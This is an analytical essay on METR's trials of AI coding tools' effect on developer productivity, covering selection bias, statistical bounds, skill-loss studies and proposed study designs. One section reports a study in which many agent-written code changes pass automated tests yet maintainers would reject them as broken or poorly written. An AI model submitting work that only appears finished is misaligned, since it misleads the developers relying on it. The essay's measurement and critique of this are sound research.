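On 24 July 2026, more than a year after those tools were current, the Chinese web portal Sina reported the 19% slowdown as news. The article, *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"), discusses the limitations of "current" AI tools and links to METR's 2025 post, but does not mention the second trial. Its title also misstates the size of the effect, because developers who take 19% longer get about 16% less done per hour.

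The old figure also appeared in discussions of the new announcement. In a March forum thread titled *METR AI Coding Research Inconclusive Because Dev Participants Refused to Complete Tasks Without AI*, one commenter cited the 19% slowdown to dispute another's claim that AI had reduced 20 hours of work to 20 minutes. A trial average can't show how AI affected a single task, and this average came from tools that were by then about a year old. Another participant complained that people kept citing the study without reading it.

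Some people had not heard about the update. In *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger at Birchtree remembers the first result being "all over the place" but says they found the February post only much later.

Dubach's essay *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, last updated in October 2026, avoids these mistakes. Dubach gives both new estimates with their intervals and points out that both intervals include a slowdown. He treats the 2025 result as valid for its setting, but "not a current verdict on experienced developers generally".

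METR started the second trial in August 2025. When it announced the results in February 2026, it had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but it could not trust them. Several accounts nevertheless gave the impression that the trial had never taken place. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports that METR tried to repeat its study in February 2026 and "could not", because developers refused to participate. Bowley, who was correct about the 18%, wrote that METR "couldn't complete" the experiment.

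Some developers did refuse to work without AI, but some reports exaggerated how many. Bort (2026), in *Study finds most developers refuse to code without AI, raising quality concerns*, writes that "most developers" won't work without AI, even on a limited number of tasks. METR reported only that a growing share did not want to do half their work without it. METR judged that the selection effects affected a minority of developers and tasks, although that minority probably included the most active users of AI.

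## How the spread of AI biased the second trial

By late 2025, many developers used AI in their ordinary work, and METR asked those in its second trial to work without it on about half of the tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to take part. Others took part but held tasks back, or never finished the ones they had to do without AI. METR considered developers declining to take part and withholding tasks the main problems, and unfinished tasks, unreliable timing, and differences in the quality and kind of work less severe.

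### Developers who stayed out

METR had more trouble recruiting and keeping developers than before, even though it paid them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the result but hesitated to return, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

Because METR randomizes tasks only after developers join, the estimated speedup can be accurate for those who stay but too low for developers in general. METR suspects it is missing the most active adopters of AI, "who may be of most interest". These developers probably also most resemble the staff of an AI laboratory, whose speed METR ultimately wants to estimate.

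METR does not say how many developers declined because of AI. Six of the original 16 did not return, but some may have had other reasons.

### Tasks held back

Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One new recruit avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, and wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

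Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them would take 1.9 hours each and the other 30 would take half an hour each. If she submits all 100, the average time with AI is (70 × 1.9 + 30 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 1.48 hours, and the change in completion time is 1.48 ÷ 2 − 1, or −26%. If she withholds some of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured gain is smaller.

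| Tasks withheld | Tasks submitted | Average time with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.48 hours | −26% |
| 20 of the 30 | 80 | 1.73 hours | −14% |
| All 30 | 70 | 1.90 hours | −5% |

The coin flip works correctly in all three cases, since the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks are equally hard. Controlling for the forecast time without AI does not remove the bias, because every task takes two hours without AI. The tasks the developer withholds differ from those she submits only in how much AI speeds them up.

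On the logarithmic scale of METR's regression, the bias in this example is larger. The three results would be about −36%, −20% and −5%.

Withholding a few long tasks can matter even more for an estimate of the total hours AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one task like those the new recruit described, which would take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If she submits only the ten short tasks, the trial finds a 5% saving. With the long task included, AI would cut her total work by nearly half, from 40 hours to 21. The figures for the long task are the recruit's forecast, however, and the first trial showed that such forecasts tend to overstate how much time AI saves.

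METR argues that selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The limit may be a loose one. In the example with 100 tasks, the developer who withholds a fifth of her tasks hides almost half of the true gain. If withheld and submitted tasks would take equally long without AI, the relationship is:

true change = (1 − w) × measured change + w × change on withheld tasks

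Here w is the share of tasks that developers withhold. Its value is unknown because METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks, not the number of tasks they withheld. The next table applies the formula to the raw estimate of −4% for newly recruited developers, ignoring chance and every other source of error.

| Share of tasks withheld | True change if AI halves the time on them | True change if AI cuts it by 90% |
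|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9% | −13% |
| 20% | −13% | −21% |
| 30% | −18% | −30% |

Some developers withheld tasks for other reasons, such as that open-ended projects are hard to describe in advance. Ruby, a participant in the first trial, mentions this difficulty in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Developers would still have withheld those tasks if they had been paid more or been more willing to work without AI.

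### Tasks left unfinished

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it. One finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks.

When developers abandon AI-disallowed tasks after the coin flip, the two conditions become unequal. Suppose ten AI-disallowed tasks take 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 10 hours. Ten AI-allowed tasks would take the same times without AI, but AI cuts each by 20%. If developers finish everything, the averages are 5.5 hours without AI and 4.4 hours with it, so the measured change is −20%, which is correct. If they abandon the two longest AI-disallowed tasks, the remaining eight average 4.5 hours, and the measured change is 4.4 ÷ 4.5 − 1, or about −2%.

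Controlling for forecast time removes some of this bias. METR's regression compares tasks with similar forecasts, so a long AI-allowed task no longer counts against AI just because developers abandoned the long tasks when AI was not allowed. With perfect forecasts, the regression would recover the full 20%.

Real forecasts are much less accurate. In the first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual time on AI-disallowed tasks was 0.59, so the forecasts accounted for about a third of the variation in times (0.59² ≈ 0.35). By a rough calculation, forecasts of that quality would remove about a third of the bias and move the result from −2% to about −9%. They would remove more of it if developers abandoned tasks they had expected to be long, and almost none if developers abandoned tasks they had expected to be short but that took a long time.

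Unfinished tasks can also make AI look better than it is. If developers abandoned the two shortest AI-disallowed tasks, perhaps because they were chores not worth doing without AI, the remaining eight would average 6.5 hours and the measured change would be −32%.

One developer finished no AI-disallowed tasks, so the trial has no data on how long that person takes without AI. If METR used the same regression as in the first trial, it compared this developer's AI-allowed tasks with other people's AI-disallowed ones. A regression that gave each developer a separate baseline would avoid the mismatch, but then this developer would contribute nothing to the estimate of AI's effect.

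Abandoned tasks probably don't explain the slowdown in the first trial. Becker and colleagues found that developers who completed all their AI-disallowed tasks slowed down by 42%, more than developers overall. If abandoning hard tasks had caused the slowdown, these developers should have slowed down less.

### Lower pay

METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more than the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It bases this view on interviews and surveys, because both the pay and the tools changed between the trials, so comparing the results cannot separate their effects.

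The pay rate could affect which tasks developers submit. If a task needs two hours by hand and half an hour with AI, a developer whose coin flip rules out AI works an extra hour and a half, which METR pays for. If she values her time at $100 an hour, she gains a net $75 from that extra work at the first trial's rate and loses $75 at the second trial's. At the lower rate, her loss grows with the time AI would have saved, so she is most discouraged from submitting the tasks on which she expects AI to save the most time.

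Pay cannot be the whole explanation, since a few developers had already objected when the rate was higher. Ruby held tasks back in the first trial, when METR's payments went to Lightcone, which runs the website LessWrong. Ruby thought the money would not have been a motive even if METR had paid Ruby directly.

### Times and results that are hard to compare

Many developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This makes it unclear what "time spent on a task" means. Suppose a fix would take an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for an hour while she does something else. If she reports 20 minutes, AI cut the time by 67%. If she reports 80 minutes, AI increased it by 33%. Active time and elapsed time are both reasonable measures, but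 a trial that mixes them cannot give a clear answer.

If a developer works on an AI-disallowed task while an agent runs on another task, stopping to check on the agent may also lengthen the time she reports for the AI-disallowed task. That would make AI look more helpful than it is.

Developers can also lose time by getting distracted while they wait for AI. Ruby describes starting a prompt, looking at social media, and staying there much longer than the prompt took to run, though this happened less often during the trial. Developers might differ on whether to count those minutes as work.

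Developers also told METR that their finished work differed between the conditions, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation and tests. If a developer uses AI to add tests she would otherwise have skipped, she takes longer but produces more, so the trial understates her gain. If another accepts untidy code from an agent and finishes early, leaving someone to clean it up months later, the trial overstates the gain.

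Finally, some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI agents. A developer might ask an agent to build a small internal tool that she would never have written by hand. If she leaves this work out of the trial, METR misses part of AI's benefit to her, but if she includes it, the hours saved overstate that benefit, because the tool was not worth the hours it would have taken her to write by hand. How much AI speeds up a task can therefore differ from how much it increases the value of her work.

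### What statistics can recover

Economists face a similar problem when they study job training. A program may raise people's wages, but researchers can only observe the wages of people who have jobs, and the program may affect who has a job. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) introduced a way to calculate a range for the effect in such cases. The method suits unfinished tasks because METR can only observe how long a task took if the developer finished it.

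In the example with ten tasks in each condition, developers finished all of the AI-allowed tasks and 80% of the AI-disallowed ones. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the surplus in the condition with more finished tasks: (100% − 80%) ÷ 100% = 20%. These are AI-allowed tasks that developers would have abandoned without AI.
2. Nobody knows which two tasks make up the surplus, so first assume that they are the two longest. The remaining AI-allowed tasks average 3.6 hours, against 4.5 hours for the finished AI-disallowed ones, which gives −20%.
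3. Then assume that they are the two shortest. The remaining tasks average 5.2 hours, which gives +16%.

The true change lies between these bounds. In this example it is at the −20% end, because developers abandoned the longest tasks, but a researcher who had only the recorded times could not rule out a 16% slowdown. The bounds also cover only the tasks that developers would finish with or without AI, so they don't measure AI's effect on the two tasks that developers would finish only with its help.

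The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that chance decides whether AI is allowed, which METR's coin flip ensures. The second, called monotonicity, is that allowing AI affects completion in only one direction. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that this must hold for every case, not just on average. If AI helps developers finish some tasks, it must never cause them to abandon others, as might happen when an agent makes a mess of the code. Lee notes that researchers can sometimes do without monotonicity by trimming both groups, but only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%.

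The width of the range depends on the difference between the completion rates, not on how much data is missing overall. Lee applied the method to Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Ninety weeks after random assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet the bounds on the program's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%. An older method, which fills in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values, gave a range from −75% to +80% for a later week.

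The first trial would need very little trimming because developers left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished in the two conditions. Excluding tasks that developers dropped deliberately, the surplus is two to three tasks, or about 2% of the AI-allowed tasks.

Larger differences can make even the direction of an effect uncertain. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to trim 29% of one group's results on one task. The estimated effect was +0.77 on the outcome scale, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90. The study advises extra caution about these bounds because monotonicity was less certain for that task.

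METR's announcement gives no completion rates for the second trial, but researchers could calculate them from the public data if those data include unfinished tasks. They might then be able to narrow the range by grouping tasks by how long developers expected them to take, calculating bounds for each group, and combining the results.

No such method can correct for tasks that developers never submitted. Lee's bounds rely on a difference in completion rates between the conditions, and tasks withheld before the coin flip create no such difference. In the example where the developer withholds 20 of her 100 tasks, she finishes everything she submits, so there is nothing to trim. The method therefore gives −14% as both bounds, although the true change is −26%.

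To correct for withheld tasks, METR would need to know how much work was missing and how much time AI would have saved on it. Open-source repositories are public, so METR could count the changes participants made outside the trial. This would roughly show the amount of missing work, but not how long it would have taken by hand. TFD's adjustment, which put the cut in completion time at 20%, had to assume both.

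### Why developers did not want to work without AI

METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' belief that AI now saves them more time. The belief is probably sincere, and METR thinks the tools had probably improved. But participants in the first trial felt faster while working more slowly, so a strong preference for AI does not prove that it saves time.

Developers may also want to keep AI because it makes the work easier. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, since walking is both slower and more tiring. A commenter on Ruby's post had heard people say that AI saved them no time overall but that working with it took less mental energy, and wondered whether people judge their productivity by how good they feel at the end of the day.

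Experiments support the idea that people can prefer a coding tool that does not make them faster. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which Copilot improved neither completion time nor success rate, yet 79% of participants preferred to have it.

Burelli and colleagues also looked for physical signs of reduced effort. They recorded the brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance of students in Italy and Denmark as they programmed with and without AI. With AI, one measure of brain activity was lower during the first task, and the students blinked more during the second. Both results are consistent with less mental engagement, but each appeared in only one of the two tasks, and heart rate and skin conductance showed no clear difference.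 This is modest evidence that AI makes programming less demanding, and it comes from students rather than experienced developers.

Using AI may also have made developers worse at working without it. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on this, most of them with beginners or people learning something new.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how AI affects learning on the job. According to Anthropic's summary, 52 mostly junior engineers were asked to write code using a Python library none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within that group, engineers who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code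 averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so their approach may not have caused this difference.

Students show a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while 26 without it scored 69%. Immediately after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later, the AI group scored 39% on a test of what they remembered, and the others scored 52%.

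Forgetting code matters most when someone has to change it later without help. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), by Sankaranarayanan, compared beginners who could use AI freely with others whose tool included an "Explanation Gate", a step designed to make them think about the code. The unrestricted group finished in 48 minutes on average and the other group in 65, with similar scores for how well their programs worked. Burelli and colleagues report that 77% of the unrestricted group failed when they later had to maintain code without AI, compared with 39% of the other group.

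People may also give up more easily once AI is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems and let some participants use GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the rest, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. Part of this difference may have arisen because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak solvers from the group without AI but not from the group that could get answers from GPT-5.

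A second experiment used a pretest to correct this, and the differences shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. It skipped 10%, compared with 7%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Skipping a problem somewhat resembles abandoning an AI-disallowed task, but these participants spent about a quarter of an hour on problems that did not affect their pay, while METR's developers were working on their own projects.

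None of these experiments shows that AI weakened the skills of METR's participants, who had a median of ten years' experience, because failing to learn something new is different from losing an established skill. A more plausible risk for experienced developers is knowing their own projects less well. Burelli and colleagues discuss "cognitive debt", the gap in understanding that builds up when AI produces code faster than developers can take it in. A maintainer who let agents write much of last year's code may need longer to change it by hand, even if her general skills are intact.

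Ten developers took part in both trials, which allows a rough test of this. Researchers could check whether these developers' AI-disallowed tasks took longer, relative to their forecasts, in the second trial. An increase would be consistent with a loss of skill or familiarity, but the test would not detect the loss if the developers had noticed it and raised their forecasts accordingly.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

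METR concludes that its estimate is "likely" a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. That is true only if AI saves more time on the missing work than on the work METR observed. Developers withheld tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, so METR's conclusion depends on those expectations at least roughly tracking the real savings.

The second trial could be biased even if developers misjudged how much time AI saved them. In the first trial, developers greatly overestimated the savings, but the slowdown from AI disappeared on the tasks where they expected it to help most. TFD's reanalysis of the second trial mildly supports this pattern, though both findings depend on small groups of tasks.

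If developers' expectations were badly wrong, the estimate would not be a lower bound. Suppose the 30 tasks in the first example take 2.2 hours with AI instead of half an hour, and the developer withholds them because she wrongly expects AI to be quick. The trial still finds a change of −5%, but the true change across all 100 tasks is about −0.5%.

The evidence about missing developers is weaker than the evidence about missing tasks. People who refuse to work without AI may gain the most from it, but Becker and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the first trial between developers with and without previous experience of Cursor, Copilot or AI chatbots. That result comes from 16 people using older tools, all of whom had agreed to work without AI on some tasks. It is weak evidence about enthusiastic users of coding agents in 2026, so METR's assumption about them is reasonable but largely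 untested.

How much of a speed gain the trial missed also depends on why developers withheld tasks. If a developer withholds a task because AI would finish it in a tenth of the time, the trial misses a large gain. If she withholds it because the work is tedious by hand, AI may save her effort but little time. If she has lost touch with her own code, AI may save her a lot of time, but partly because she has become slower without it. That saving would be a real benefit to her now, but better tools would account for only part of it.

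The remaining errors could push the estimate in either direction. METR judged them less severe than the selection effects but did not publish an estimate of their size, and the raw results are close enough to zero that a modest error could change their sign. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes without AI and developers report 115 minutes with it, a change of −4%. If they forgot to count ten minutes spent supervising an agent, the true time would be 125 minutes, a change of +4%.

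METR's reasoning therefore supports the view that the trial probably understated AI's benefit. It does not establish a lower bound in Lee's sense, which would follow from stated assumptions and hold however unfavorable the missing results were. This distinction matters most for the new recruits, whose estimated gain was only 4%.

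## The replacement designs METR proposed

METR could pay developers more to work without AI, or it could study them in a way that lets them keep their tools. Its February 2026 post lists six lines of research it planned to explore, each described in a few sentences without dates, budgets or sample sizes.

| Option | Developers who stay out | Tasks held back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive, better-paid experiments | Fewer | Fewer, if developers must submit all their work | Expensive, and misses long projects |
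| Observational data | Nobody gives up AI, but some may not share their records | None, if the records cover all work | No comparison with working without AI |
| Questionnaires | Nobody gives up AI, but some may not answer | None, if the questions cover all work | Relies on developers' own estimates |
| Fixed-task experiments | Still a problem | None | The task may not resemble real work |
| Evaluations of agents alone | No developers needed | None | Leaves out the person using the AI |
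| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | More | Somewhat fewer | Much less precise |

### Paying more for less time

METR's first option keeps random assignment but makes the experiment shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay. METR expects more developers to comply. Doing half of one's work without AI is easier to accept for a week than for several months. If developers had to submit everything they did that week, they would also find it harder to hold tasks back. But they could still postpone a task until the week was over, and a one-week trial would miss any project that takes longer.

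Higher pay brings back developers who dislike working without AI but will do it for enough money. Suppose three developers would need $40, $120 and $400 an hour to take part. At $50 an hour METR recruits only the first, and at $150 it also recruits the second. The third still stays out, and she may be the one AI helps most. But she may just have a well-paid job, so her high rate does not prove that AI saves her a lot of time.

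If tasks take two hours each, 800 of them cost $80,000 at $50 an hour, $240,000 at $150 and $640,000 at $400. Rates may have to keep rising. In a research note on coding agents, METR (2026) observes that trials like its first one are becoming more expensive as developers give up more by working without AI.

The price a developer sets for working without AI would show how much she values it. If she will do a task for $100 with AI but wants $250 to do it without, AI is worth about $150 to her on that task. To get an honest answer, METR would use a standard method from economics. It would ask for the lowest extra payment she would accept to work without AI, then draw an amount at random. If the draw was at least as high as her answer, she would work without AI and receive the amount drawn. Otherwise she would keep AI and get nothing extra. She would have no reason to exaggerate, because a higher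 answer could not raise the amount drawn and might rule out a payment she would have accepted.

The price a developer asks for giving up AI would reflect the time and tedium of working by hand, as well as her beliefs about AI. Developers in the first trial would probably have asked for extra money to give up a tool that was slowing them down. The price would therefore show how much developers value AI, and METR would still have to compare it with measured times.

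Randomizing the pay would allow that comparison. Suppose METR offers $50 an hour to half of the developers it invites and $200 to the other half. At $50, 40% join and AI saves them 10% of their time on average. At $200, 60% join and the average saving is 15%. The extra developers make up a third of the better-paid group, so AI must have saved them about 25%, since (2 × 10% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 15%. The result would test METR's assumption that the missing developers gain more from AI. The method works only if METR can separate pay's effect on who joins from its effect on which tasks they submit, and if pay does not change how fast they work. The trial would also need many developers to estimate the difference precisely.

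### Watching developers or asking them

METR can also collect data on developers' ordinary work. People who avoided the trial because of its rules might agree to this, since they could use AI as usual. Developers with confidential code might still refuse.

It is hard to work out what would have happened without AI. METR's post mentions that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, but that figure doesn't show how many of those commits developers would otherwise have written by hand. If they would have written none of them, AI raised the total by about 4%. If they would have written all of them, AI did not raise the total, but it may have saved a great many hours.

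Transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents contain more detail. They show what a developer asked for and roughly how long she worked on it, but someone still has to estimate how long she would have taken by hand. Developers also give agents the tasks that suit agents, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the time saved across all the developers' work. METR had tried this method on its own staff's transcripts a week before the February post.

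Questionnaires are cheap and can reach heavy users of AI. METR hopes to get useful answers by choosing the questions carefully and combining the questionnaires with time-use studies, in which people record how they spend their day. Developers can report fairly well how many hours they spent reviewing code yesterday, though they can only guess how long the day's work would have taken without AI.

No single correction for self-reported speedups fits both METR's first trial and Peng and colleagues' Copilot experiment. Developers in the first trial believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, while the measured factor was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to a later survey with an average of 2x would give about 1.3x. But the programmers in the Copilot experiment underestimated their gain. The wording of survey questions also matters. In a May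 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of their work, because it expected changes in speed to be larger.

### Giving everyone the same task

In a fixed-task experiment, METR would choose the tasks, so developers could not hold back the ones they wanted to use AI for. Developers could still refuse to take part, but fewer might, because spending an afternoon on an assigned task would not delay their own projects.

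A fixed task also solves some of the second trial's measurement problems. METR could decide in advance whether to count the time spent waiting for an agent. Reviewers could compare the quality of everyone's solutions to the same problem without knowing who had used AI.

The result would depend heavily on the task, however. If AI halved the time it takes to write a small new program but made no difference to repairing an old library, an experiment would find a 50% saving with the first task and none with the second. Neither result would show how much time AI saves in an ordinary week, which includes both kinds of work. As in Google's trial, most participants would also be working on unfamiliar code.

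Each participant typically provides only one completion time, so the experiment needs many people. Even with 96 engineers, Google's trial could not rule out that AI had no effect. Using several tasks would make the result more representative, but METR would need more people or more hours from each participant.

METR can avoid the refusals if every participant gets AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that did this by randomly assigning each person one of two AI models. This design measures one model's advantage over the other, so it cannot show how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI.

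### Testing agents on their own

METR also evaluates agents by giving them tasks to complete without human help. It considers these evaluations clearly relevant to productivity, and they don't require any developer to work without AI. But an agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time the agent saves the person using it.

The Decoder, a technology news site, discusses this problem in its coverage of a METR study that compared the costs of agents and people. METR expected people using AI wisely to do better than either people or agents alone, but warned that in its own earlier work, people with AI had sometimes done worse than people without it. Measuring the combination properly would require a controlled experiment, so METR would again have to find people willing to work without AI.

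Agents are also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. In its February progress report, METR wrote that its expanded task set was already "nearly saturated", leaving little room to measure better models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

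### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

Work can also pass a benchmark when a developer would not consider it finished. METR studied this in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes automated tests.

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes written by agents. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project (merge it) without being told who had written it.

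The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's standards.

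The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid solution. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found this mistake in only one problem.

METR also calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the difference is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because most of the tasks were of similar length.

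The effect on productivity depends on what happens to the rejected code. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes her 10 minutes. Suppose also that the agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and she does the rest herself.

| What happens to the changes that pass | Average time | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| All are ready to use | 34 minutes | −43% |
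| Half need another 30 minutes of work | 43 minutes | −28% |
| Half are useless, and she starts again | 52 minutes | −13% |

If checking takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the last case becomes 62 minutes, and the agent slows her down. So an agent with the same benchmark score of 60% could save her a lot of time or slow her down slightly. The best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems, and METR thinks the maintainers' decisions make the slowdown in its first trial "slightly less surprising".

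The study may understate how useful the agents were, because they had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, it told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents' changes to pass.

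The halving should not be applied to the models of late 2026, because the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The human solutions were also small, changing only about 17 lines on average. The benchmark was going out of use as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published two weeks before METR's study, calls it "increasingly contaminated", which means models may have seen the problems or solutions during training.

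A benchmark that overstates agents' usefulness could still track their progress if it always overstated it by the same amount. METR could not tell whether it did. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the difference was smaller and very uncertain when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

### Randomizing developers instead of tasks

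The last option is to have each developer use AI on all of her tasks or on none of them. METR would no longer randomize each task separately, which removes one reason for developers to hold some back. METR expects this to solve only part of the problem. Developers who list their tasks before learning which group they are in may still leave out the ones they would hate to do without AI, and if they list them afterwards, the two groups may choose different kinds of work.

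More developers would probably decline to join, because half of those who joined would have to give up AI for the entire trial. Some might also leave after learning that they were in the group without AI.

One advantage of the design is that developers in the group without AI would have no agents running on other tasks. METR could also compare everything the two groups produced, including work that developers would not have attempted without AI.

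The main statistical drawback is lower precision. Some developers are consistently slower than others or take on bigger tasks, so 14 tasks from one person provide less information than 14 tasks from 14 people. The second trial had 57 developers and just over 800 tasks, or about 14 each. Suppose lasting differences between developers account for 20% of the variance in log task times, and differences among each developer's own tasks account for the rest. Two tasks by the same developer then have a correlation of 0.2.

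The average of one developer's 14 tasks has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 14 = 0.257. For 14 tasks by different people it would be 1 ÷ 14 = 0.071, which is 3.6 times smaller. The general formula, where m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the correlation, gives the same answer:

increase in variance = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6

The 800 tasks would therefore provide as much information as about 220 independent ones. Confidence intervals would be about 1.9 times as wide, since their width grows with the square root of the variance. The rough interval for the second trial's pooled result, −16% to +5%, would widen to about −24% to +16%.

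METR would need about 205 developers instead of 57 to make up for this. Asking each developer to do more tasks would hardly help, because the 0.2 stays the same regardless of the number of tasks. Doubling the tasks per developer from 14 to 28 would lower the variance by only 11%.

The loss could be even greater compared with METR's existing design. When a developer works in both conditions, METR can compare her with herself, so her general speed cancels out and only the 0.8 is left. Switching to the new design would therefore multiply the variance by 3.6 ÷ 0.8 = 4.5.

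The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Correlation between a developer's tasks | Increase in variance | Independent tasks that 800 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.65 times | 485 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 times | 350 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 times | 220 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 times | 130 |

Controlling for developers' forecasts could lower the correlation. If one developer mostly builds large features and another mostly fixes small bugs, their times will differ even if they work equally fast. Their forecasts will differ too, so a regression that includes the forecasts removes much of this difference.

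Suppose forecasts remove 0.35 of the total variance, about the same share as in the first trial. Of this, 0.15 comes from differences between developers and 0.20 from differences among each developer's tasks. The correlation falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.08, and the variance increases by a factor of 2 instead of 3.6. The 800 tasks would then be worth about 400.

Forecasts cannot correct for every difference between developers, because one developer may always take twice as long as she expects while another forecasts accurately. If forecasts mainly explained the differences among each developer's own tasks, the correlation among those tasks could rise, although the estimate would still become somewhat more precise. METR could calculate this correlation from its existing data before deciding how many developers to recruit.

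### Which options METR has pursued

By early December 2026, METR had published work on four of the six options. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and further evaluations of agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added non-public evidence from inside the company. The November pilot used a fixed task, although everyone in it had AI.

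As of mid-November, METR had published no results from a shorter, better-paid version of its original trial or from one that randomized developers. These are the two options that would directly compare developers with and without AI on their own work. Neither appears in METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, though METR may have tried them without publishing the results.

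## Transcripts and surveys, February to May 2026

In early 2026, METR tried two methods that let people keep using AI. It estimated time savings from its own staff's sessions with a coding agent, and it surveyed technical workers about how much AI helped them.

### Time savings in METR's own transcripts

Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven members of the technical staff had produced in January 2026. METR published the results on 17 February as *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. For each person and day, Deng calculated:

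time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

The calculation had four steps:

1. Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Twelve windows make two hours. A window counted only once, even if the person was using several sessions.
2. GPT-4o summarized what the agent had done, leaving the code changes intact.
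3. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and worked out which requests had succeeded. It then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful work.
4. Deng divided the day's total estimate by the time from the first step. If GPT-5's estimates add up to eight hours and the person was active for two, the factor is 4x.

The instructions told GPT-5 to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

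Counting windows avoids a problem in the second trial, where developers did not know whether to report the time they spent waiting for an agent. But the method can overestimate or underestimate working time, because one short message counts as ten minutes of work and half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message may not count at all.

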